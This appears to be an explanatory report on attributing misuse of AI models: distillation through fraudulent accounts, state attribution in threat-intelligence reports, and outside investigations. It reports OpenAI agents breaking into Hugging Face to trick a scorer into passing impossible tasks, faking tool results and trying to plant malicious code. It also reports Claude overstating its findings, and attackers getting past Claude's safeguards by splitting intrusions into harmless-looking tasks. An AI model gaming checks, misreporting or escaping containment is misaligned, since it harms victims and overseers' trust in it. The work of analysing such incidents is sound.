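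Resellers often have logs that could connect each request to a customer, because some save their customers' conversations to sell as training data. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used conversations from such resellers. But a reseller that sells conversations without its customers' knowledge is unlikely to volunteer the logs to an investigator, and it may not have kept the customers' names with them.

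Sometimes the reseller is a front for an AI developer. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that the service exists to collect answers for training. The choice of models is weak evidence for this, since a reseller with Chinese customers might stock only the models they cannot buy directly. Ownership records or payments between the two companies would be much better evidence of their connection, but Anthropic does not explain how it established that connection.

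A customer can also be a real company working for a client it does not name. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites supported different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying, but Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were. LKM's contracts and invoices would probably identify them, whereas Claude's usage records would do so only if someone at the agency had typed in a client's name.

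### The distillation cases

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do it with their own models, but Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude without permission. It made the first accusations in February 2026. In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to a US Senate committee. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the letter's figures. The September report covered seven companies.

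| Accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported 23 February | Over 16 million, of which MiniMax over 13 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June | About 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
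| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals cannot be added together. The September report has no exchange counts for SenseTime or MiniMax.

Many of these accounts would have looked ordinary on their own. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days, an average of fewer than six a day each. Anthropic therefore looked for things the accounts had in common. In February, it cited network addresses, request metadata (technical details that accompany a request) and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

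Payment methods and timing link accounts to each other more reliably than to a developer. A reseller that spreads its customers' requests over thousands of accounts could produce the same patterns whoever the customers were. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool had also been carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic had attributed everything in that pool to Alibaba, it would have blamed Alibaba for its competitors' requests.

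Anthropic needed evidence from the requests themselves to link a pool to a developer. Alibaba's system had added a fixed prompt to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning, which would help separate Alibaba's requests from other traffic. In the February cases, Anthropic traced metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This seems to be the strongest evidence for naming those two companies, but Anthropic only described the metadata, so outsiders cannot check the link to either company.

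Anthropic's claims have some corroboration. Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms in some cases. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, five of which were among the seven Anthropic accused. But their advisory gets dates wrong, saying DeepSeek harvested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was released.

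The companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry sent outside business hours, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

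In July, a US official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, and China replied that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). In September, China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). That reply does not address who was using the accounts.

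### The users behind the developers

Even if Anthropic named the right developers, the requests it received did not always come from them. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed they were using Kimi when they uploaded surveillance data from cameras in Chengdu about a single person.

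Anthropic's account records for Moonshot's operation mostly pointed to Singapore and Japan. An investigator who traced the activity through the false accounts and the reseller to Moonshot might have concluded that the AI company itself was following someone around Chengdu. To identify the customer, the investigator would have needed Moonshot's own usage records.

Xiaomi saved conversations that customers had with its own models and replayed them through Claude. The requests contained names and contact details of hundreds of Xiaomi users who had not sent anything to Claude or received its answers. Anthropic's logs showed when the conversations were replayed, not when they took place. In the OALABS case, a CV helped researchers identify the attacker, but the personal details in Xiaomi's requests would have led to uninvolved people.

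### What identity checks can add

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from China, Russia or Iran, where it does not offer Claude. It bans accounts that fail. Choosing a particular model does not trigger the check. For the most advanced biological capabilities, Anthropic now argues that developers should offer access only through programmes for trusted users, which would mean checking people before they start. In February, it had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most.

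These identity checks will probably hinder a large reseller more than a lone attacker. Someone running 5,380 accounts might need thousands of identities, while an attacker with one account needs only one person to pass the check. That person may do so willingly and then let the attacker use the account. The provider's record would then accurately identify the person who passed the check, who isn't the attacker.

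The person whose identity was verified may also not know that the account exists. The criminal who stole the AI vendor's keys also ran lookalike verification pages, on which victims completed a service's real identity check while the criminal captured their documents and the verified session. Anthropic does not report anyone using this method against its own checks, but a developer deceived this way would have genuine documents from someone who never knowingly opened the account. That could make a false attribution more convincing than if the developer had checked nobody. Comparing the device and network address used during the check with those used later might reveal that someone else had taken over the session. Neither the identity check nor this comparison helps much with a stolen API key, because the key's owner may have completed the check years earlier.

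### When the false trail leads to a country

The country in a provider's records is no more reliable than the name. For example, a Chinese company that ran deceptive dating apps sent its Claude traffic through an American address. If the resulting messages had been part of an attack on another government, the address would have pointed to the United States.

DeepSeek's forwarding could have led to a more worrying mistake. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, like Moonshot, had passed customers' requests to Claude. One customer was an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the requests contained live credentials for a Russian government database. If somebody had broken into that database the same week, an investigator with only Anthropic's records would have found the credentials in requests that a Chinese company had sent through accounts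 it had tried to hide, and might well have accused China of the break-in. DeepSeek's records could have shown that the credentials came from a customer who was already working with the agency's data.

An investigator should therefore treat an account name and the country attached to it as leads to corroborate with records from someone other than the provider. Depending on the case, those records might come from the key's owner, a reseller, a bank, or the company whose model the user thought they were using. If none of them can or will help, the investigator can report which account the requests came through, but should not present its holder or the holder's country as the culprit.

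## Linking misuse of a model to a state

AI developers sometimes blame a government for misuse of their models, usually in threat-intelligence reports, where a company describes hostile activity it has observed and names who it believes is responsible. The name and country on a user's account may both be false, so the developer needs other evidence of whom the user works for.

### From an account to a government

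Users often reveal who they are in what they tell the model. Anthropic found three influence operations run from Iran, where it blocks access to Claude. The users had hidden their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which route traffic through another country. But they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what they did there, and their documents had the institutions' branding in the footers.

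Users also lie to models. Someone in China drafting a specification for an anti-torpedo weapon posed as an American defence manufacturer. A team in Russia building software for attack drones claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged the team to be freelancers. A hacker who claims to work for a security company is probably trying to get past a safeguard. A remark is more credible if the user gained nothing by making it, as when an official pastes in a ministry template, probably just to get the formatting to match.

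A user's language is not enough to link misuse to a state, since the Russian speakers in Anthropic's September 2026 report include suspected spies, an extortionist and the drone team. The language of a model's output is weaker evidence than the language of the user's instructions, because a model can write in languages the user doesn't know. One Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic had Claude conduct conversations in Syrian dialect.

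Working hours have a similar problem, because agents also run at night. One Chinese-speaking group had tools that kept collecting material while its members were away. The times when a person typed prompts or gave approvals are more useful, but even a regular office day only suggests a time zone, and Beijing shares its time zone with Singapore, Taipei and Perth.

The choice of targets suggests who would benefit from an operation, but doesn't necessarily show who ordered it. One person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District automated the production of fake news that favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Some of it also suited India. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work, and no evidence that any state had. Targets are better evidence of state involvement when only a government could use the results. In an operation against Uyghurs in Syria,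 the user looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic argues that nobody could exploit such family ties without help from China's domestic security services.

Tools can link an account to a known hacking group if the group wrote them. They help much less if the attacker used PentAGI, a framework for AI-run attacks that anyone can download. Network addresses are often better at linking accounts to one another than to a government. In one Chinese surveillance case, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients.

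Tips from partners can supply evidence that the developer lacks. After a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic removed an account that produced pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station. Anthropic says the project's reporting also independently confirmed who was using the account. This confirmation is valuable because the project and Anthropic had different evidence. Their findings were not fully independent, however, since Anthropic's staff knew from the tip what they might find.

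| Evidence | What the developer can see | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Users' remarks about themselves | Whole conversations | Only what the developer publishes, against public records of the people named |
| Language | Instructions and uploaded documents | Published posts, and comments in code left on a server |
| Working hours | The time of each prompt | Times in victims' logs, which may reflect an agent's activity |
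| Targets | Target lists, including plans nobody carried out | Attacks that victims notice and disclose |
| Tools | Code as the user and the model wrote it | Malware recovered from victims |
| Network addresses | Addresses used to reach the model | Addresses used against victims |
| Tips | Whatever the partner sent | The partner's evidence, if it publishes any |

Most entries in the last column are useful only if the developer publishes enough detail for an outsider to recognise the same activity.

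### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected someone using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies in several countries. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days, staff mapped the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and the authorities. In November, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's term for people it has seen abusing AI.

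The attackers specified a target and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless in isolation and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and tested stolen credentials. Claude also sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence and kept notes that another person could use to resume the work.

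People chose the targets and approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They also authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, at least for particularly sensitive systems, and decided which data to take and keep. People therefore directed the intrusions, even though they did not specify most of the steps.

### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. It is also unclear what total the percentage refers to, because Anthropic put the human contribution at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", which could include much besides tactical work.

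Anthropic's report gives times for two worked examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Claude therefore accounted for about 86 to 99 percent of the combined time in each example, so the headline figure may well measure something other than time.

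The figure for Claude's share of the work appears to leave out building the software that Claude needed to run the attacks. The share would fall close to zero if one counted only decisions to pick a target, break in or keep data.

Some of the activity was also worthless. Claude frequently exaggerated its findings, reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Suppose Claude carried out 900 operations and people carried out 100. A count based on request volumes would put Claude's share at 90 percent, but if 500 of its operations were wasted on false leads, its share of the useful ones would be 400 out of 500, or 80 percent.

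Some security researchers doubted that a model could have done so much. That doubt has weakened because outsiders have since obtained logs of other attacks, from the OALABS case and the Mexican break-ins. These logs make the kind of attack Anthropic described much more believable, though they do not confirm its percentage.

### The dispute over naming China

Anthropic's original report presented Chinese state sponsorship as fact, without giving a confidence level. Its separate announcement of the campaign made the attribution with high confidence. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected what the announcement said about the speed of the attack but left the attribution unchanged. In September 2026, it called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". This may just be looser wording, but anyone who quotes the original report will make the attribution sound more certain than Anthropic now does.

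Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Anthropic may have left them out partly because the attackers mostly used standard open-source tools, whose file fingerprints would also appear in many legitimate security tests. But Anthropic also described dedicated machines for running commands remotely and a system that received signals from compromised computers. These must have had network addresses. If Anthropic had published them, other organisations could have searched their logs for the same attackers, and researchers could have compared the addresses with those of known Chinese groups.

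The more serious complaint is that Anthropic gave no basis for naming China. It described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, with valuable targets, and found signs that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams. All of this could equally describe another government's hackers, and criminals also pass access to each other. Anthropic compared the operation's scale to that of state campaigns, but much of that scale came from using Claude. The company itself later warned that an attack's sophistication is now weak evidence of who is behind it.

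China's government denies such accusations and says it opposes hacking, according to The National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*. A general denial is weak evidence of innocence, but Anthropic had not published any specifics that Chinese officials could have rebutted, such as an address or a company name.

Anthropic said it was publishing the case to help others protect themselves, and acknowledged that it could see only how the attackers used Claude. It had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so the people best placed to act may have received evidence that the public did not. Keeping some evidence private is reasonable, since attackers can learn from a report which of their mistakes gave them away. But this does not explain why Anthropic did not name the kinds of evidence it relied on. For example, it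 could have said whether the attackers shared servers with a known group, without identifying the servers.

As of December 2026, no government or other company appears to have publicly confirmed the attribution. Anthropic's September report adds no evidence about the group, which it seems to call GTG-10002. Anthropic may have had strong grounds for its conclusion, but outsiders have to rely on the company's word.

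### The reports of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and outsiders can check much more of it than of similar reporting from OpenAI. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that it includes indicators of compromise and in-depth analysis of several campaigns, which OpenAI's reporting does not. But Martin points out that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers cannot use the report to estimate how much misuse comes from any one country.

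Developers have also started to share information with each other. A tip from OpenAI about a banned user who had returned to its platform led Anthropic to a network producing political posts in Kenya. Anthropic thought the posts were plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence of government involvement.

Google has an advantage over both companies because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's cases, Google's Gemini model and the group's research. CyberInsider lists the September edition's sources as Mandiant investigations, Google's tracking of hacking groups, and activity its platforms had detected. If an attacker uses Gemini, Google may be able to match traces on the victim's machines with the attacker's requests to the model. Anthropic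 normally needs another company's help to do that.

Google's reporting includes a China-linked group that the company has tracked since 2023. The National CIO Review reports that the group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America, including their unpublished AI research. Years of tracking give Google a record of the group's tools and habits to compare with new activity. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 does not mention any such history.

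At that point, Google had not seen a fully automated hacking campaign. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because people approved each stage of the GTG-1002 attacks. On 16 November 2026, Google reported the first one it had seen. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that monitored security updates to popular software, identified the flaw each one fixed, and attacked machines that had not yet installed the update. Stolen data on the attackers' server suggested they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

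Google named neither a group nor a state. It called the hackers Russian-speaking because the code contained Russian comments, including an instruction to enter API keys in a configuration file rather than in a chat. An AI coding assistant may well have written that comment, in which case it is evidence of the language the user was writing in. It could also have been planted. Google's restraint seems right, since the targets didn't clearly point to a government either. In the same report, Google described a "China-nexus" group building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. "Nexus" implies a connection with China but leaves open whether officials gave the orders.

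### Three state-linked cases

The cases below are all from Anthropic's September report. The last column lists gaps in the report, though Anthropic may have given the missing details to the authorities privately.

| Case | Evidence described | Conclusion and confidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, espionage against Ukraine and Europe | A Russian speaker's online name, malware names, methods, more than 20 targeted organisations | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group; no confidence level | Which traces tied the accounts to the group |
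| GTG-84002, campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | A file of standing instructions naming senior officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as recipients; funding of fake accounts | Linked to UAE government officials; high confidence | The officials' names and proof of the funding |
| GTG-14010, recruitment of informants on Uyghurs in Syria | Work in Chinese, targets, payment offers, bids for government surveillance contracts | Contractor for Chinese state security; low confidence | The client, and any order from it |

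Outsiders can test the Midnight Blizzard case best, because researchers can compare the attackers' methods and malware with what other victims found. The attackers broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that delivered malware, a method that Microsoft had described in July 2026. They also exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system. Western intelligence agencies had already attributed Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, as Martin explains, so the link to the Russian state does not depend on Anthropic.

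The comparison with Microsoft's report would be even more convincing if Anthropic had dated the hotel attacks. Anyone could have copied the method after July, but the user is much less likely to be an imitator if Claude's records show them working on it earlier.

In the UAE case, Anthropic had evidence that no victim could have collected. The user's standing instructions, which Claude received in hundreds of sessions, described an operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally. The user also ran about 300 fake social media accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with rules to keep the UAE out of both speeches. The instructions are good evidence of what the user wanted but weaker evidence that officials had ordered it. The user listed senior officials as recipients, but a contractor hoping for government work might do the same. Proof that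 state money paid for the accounts would help settle whether officials were behind the operation, but Anthropic says only that the user funded them.

Anthropic was more cautious about the operation in Syria, although the user's aims closely matched China's. The user extracted messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups, identified people under financial or family pressure, and offered some of them money for information about Uyghur military units. The user had also drafted bids for surveillance contracts with Chinese government bodies. This suggests a contractor looking for customers, but low confidence in that conclusion seems appropriate because someone inside a state agency might have similar documents.

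A fourth case shows how hard it can be to distinguish people who spy for a state from people who hope to. Anthropic traced an espionage operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. They had scouted foreign government networks and collected military documents that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But two of them were undergraduates, and one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Their hands-on intrusions were all against targets in China. Anthropic did not say that the state had directed them, and on this evidence they might have been practising, working for a contractor or building a portfolio.

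### Reading a threat-intelligence report

A reader deciding whether to accept that a state was responsible should check:

- **The claim.** "State-sponsored" and "state-directed" imply support or orders. "State-aligned" may mean only that the activity suited the government.
- **The confidence level and what it applies to.** A company can be highly confident that two accounts had the same user and still be unsure who employed that user.
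- **The evidence for the country.** Skill, scale and valuable targets are not enough, and language needs support from something else.
- **Indicators that others can search for.** Without addresses, file fingerprints or account names, another organisation cannot look for the same activity in its own records.
- **Where any confirmation came from.** A news story that repeats the developer's report adds nothing. A victim's logs or an earlier investigation might.
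- **How the company counted.** A figure for AI's share of an attack means little unless the company says what it counted and whether that includes failures and preparation.
- **Later wording.** A company may describe the same case less firmly in a later report than in the one that made the news.

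## Weighing evidence from a company with a stake in the answer

Anthropic stood to gain from naming China as the state behind GTG-1002. The attribution could still be correct, but readers who cannot check it have to consider whether Anthropic might have named China even if its evidence had been weaker.

### What each answer is worth

When a foreign state misuses a developer's model, the developer can present itself as another victim. Its lawyers can argue that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped a government's hackers, and its customers may conclude that the safeguards are good enough to stop ordinary criminals. Blaming a foreign state can also help the developer politically. Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and an attack by Chinese state hackers strengthens that argument, whether or not anyone at the company had it in mind.

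A developer also has reasons to admit that its model was at fault. Many employees can see the logs, so a concealed incident may leak, as parts of the OpenAI story did to Reuters. Law enforcement may also be investigating. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Lying to federal investigators is a crime in the United States even if the original incident was an accident. If customers caught a developer lying about one incident, they would also have little reason to believe its next threat-intelligence report.

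Cloud operators also have conflicts of interest. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and rents computers to it, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic. If an investigator asked one of these operators whether a developer's machines had connected to a victim, an honest answer could upset a very large customer and reduce the value of the operator's investment. Operators also have an interest in blaming their own security failures on customers. Modal said that a customer, not its own platform, had let OpenAI's agents in. That is probably true, but it also suited Modal to say so.

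### What companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic both named their own models in 2026, so developers do not always blame someone else. Anthropic's admission is the better evidence of candour. By the time OpenAI went public, Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, so a cover-up would probably have failed. None of the victims that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything, so it could have kept quiet with much less risk. However, OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier had made such an admission less damaging.

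Even a company that admits its model was responsible has a stake in the explanation, because an escape by a brilliant model is more flattering than a badly sealed test. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, called the OpenAI incident a control failure, because any model that could do what this one did "was not fully contained in a sandbox". In its first account, Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup. A month later, it put more of the blame on its models.

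xAI blamed an employee for Grok's "white genocide" answers in May 2025. According to Newsday (2025), the company said that someone on its staff had made an "unauthorized modification" at 3:15 one morning. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok's instructions told it to censor criticism of Donald Trump and of Elon Musk, whose company xAI is. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said then that an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone.

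There is good evidence that somebody changed Grok's instructions in May. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck noted that Grok made nearly identical points in reply to unrelated questions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. There is much less evidence that the change was unauthorised. xAI does not appear to have named the employee or published a record of who made and approved the edit. Grok's answers echoed views that Musk had often expressed. This gave readers a reason to want that record, but it does not show that Musk or any manager ordered the change. An employee could have shared those views or wanted to please the owner.

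xAI did promise to publish Grok's system prompts, so that outsiders could see later changes. This is a useful check, but only on one of the ways a company can steer a model. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in April tests, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed.

There appears to be no proven case of an AI developer falsely blaming a state for an incident. That is only mildly reassuring, because the records that could prove such a case would usually belong to the developer.

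The nearest example comes from outside AI. When the social media platform X went down in March 2025, its owner, Elon Musk, said that "a large, coordinated group and/or a country" was involved, and later that the attackers had network addresses "in the Ukraine area". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont replied that the addresses came from all over the world (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). *Experts debunk Elon Musk's claim Ukraine caused X outage* (Villegas, 2025) reported that a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also questioned the claim. The day after the outage, *The Trump administration says it has no clue* (Madhani and Miller, 2025) reported that US officials had not determined who was responsible. Musk's hint about Ukraine was therefore unsupported, but nobody seems to have proved it false.

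### How far a statement should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a state was behind an attack. If a developer then blames a state, the reader should multiply those odds by the chance that the developer would say this if it were true, divided by the chance that it would say it if it were false. The figures below are invented.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if true | Chance of hearing it if false | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
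|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A state did it", from a developer that would say so regardless | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| "A state did it", from a developer that leans towards saying so | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| "A state did it", from an investigator with no stake | 90% | 5% | 18 | 82% |
| "Our own model did it and nobody told it to", from the developer | 50% | 1% | 50 | 93% |

The last row also starts from 20 percent, but for the explanation that the developer's own model acted autonomously. Here the developer would confess only half the time if it were responsible. A confession is still very strong evidence, because a developer would hardly ever make one falsely. Silence is much weaker evidence. It lowers the probability that the model acted autonomously from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

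Published evidence can make up for a developer's interest. Suppose the developer in the second row also publishes server addresses that match a known state group's, and that such a match would turn up 60 percent of the time if the state was responsible and 5 percent if it was not, a ratio of 12. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives 18, which brings the reader to 82 percent, as if the claim had come from somebody with no stake. But if the developer checked dozens of traces and published only the one that pointed to a state, the ratio for that trace should be much lower than 12.

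Nobody knows these probabilities for a real company, but its past reports are a rough guide. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said several times that it had found no evidence of state direction, even where blaming a state would have made the report more newsworthy. Its accusations therefore deserve more weight than those of a company that attributes every attack to a government.

### The outside check at OpenAI

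After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 at list prices.

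METR had recently set out what a full investigation of an incident like this would need, and got only some of it.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 percent of the activity, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 to 13 July |
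| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, which let them test whether OpenAI had given them a fair selection of transcripts. OpenAI had at first provided only about 285, which it picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

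Comparing transcripts with messages is a good way to check an interested company's evidence, because to hide a large group of transcripts, OpenAI would also have had to remove the matching messages. The check is not conclusive, since both sets of records came from OpenAI. The agents may also have interfered with the records. At least 96 transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, apparently as small tests, so even a log of tool calls can be wrong.

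OpenAI had said that its models carried out the attack to look for the test's answers. METR found in the investigation that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. About 700 of the about 1,200 agents that had used the board joined the attack.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with METR. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact anything not public except the general scope and terms, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

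The investigators had six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent they were reading about. One described an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out.

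METR also disclosed its own incentives. It depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It acknowledged that these concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions.

Critics thought these terms were too restrictive for the investigation to count as independent. OpenAI had chosen a narrow period, could remove passages it disliked, and could decline to invite METR back. Gyges (2026) makes a similar case about METR's work at Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants because some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses.

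METR replies that OpenAI set a strong precedent by being forthcoming, inviting the investigators back twice and giving them more data when they asked. The results partly support METR, since OpenAI let it publish much that was embarrassing. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a blog post, found METR's report far more alarming than OpenAI's own, which it said showed "a distinct lack of self-reflection". But the critics are right about the scope. The outsiders were not allowed to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, and those were the questions on which OpenAI had the most to lose. The report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of how well OpenAI handled the incident.

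Outside investigators have since gained more access, but readers still see little of the evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's, which METR used to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

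METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, but wrote in the private version that it was plausibly more than two. A company could likewise publish a firm attribution of an incident and keep its doubts private. An outside reader of the private version can reveal such a difference even if the evidence has to stay secret.

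### Microsoft and the 2023 email intrusion

Cloud computing offers an earlier example of a company controlling the evidence about its own failure. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. It used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, agreed with Microsoft that the group had ties to China. But the Board found that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of security failures at Microsoft.

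The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in mid-June. The department paid for a premium licence that included a log of each access to a mailbox, and its staff had written an alert, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched this log for unusual activity. Few if any of the other victims had the licence.

The Commerce Department did not have the extra logging. Microsoft switched it on after learning of the attack but had not collected the earlier data, so Commerce could not fully investigate what the hackers had done. Microsoft first said the hackers had got into Commerce's data on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed they had been there since 6 June. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying Microsoft's claims about earlier activity because the British victims also lacked the logs.

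On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It wrote that a system crash in 2021 had left the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory, and that the hackers had most probably taken it from there. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

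Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause would tend to believe that it had fixed the vulnerability. But Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key and lacked the logs to find out.

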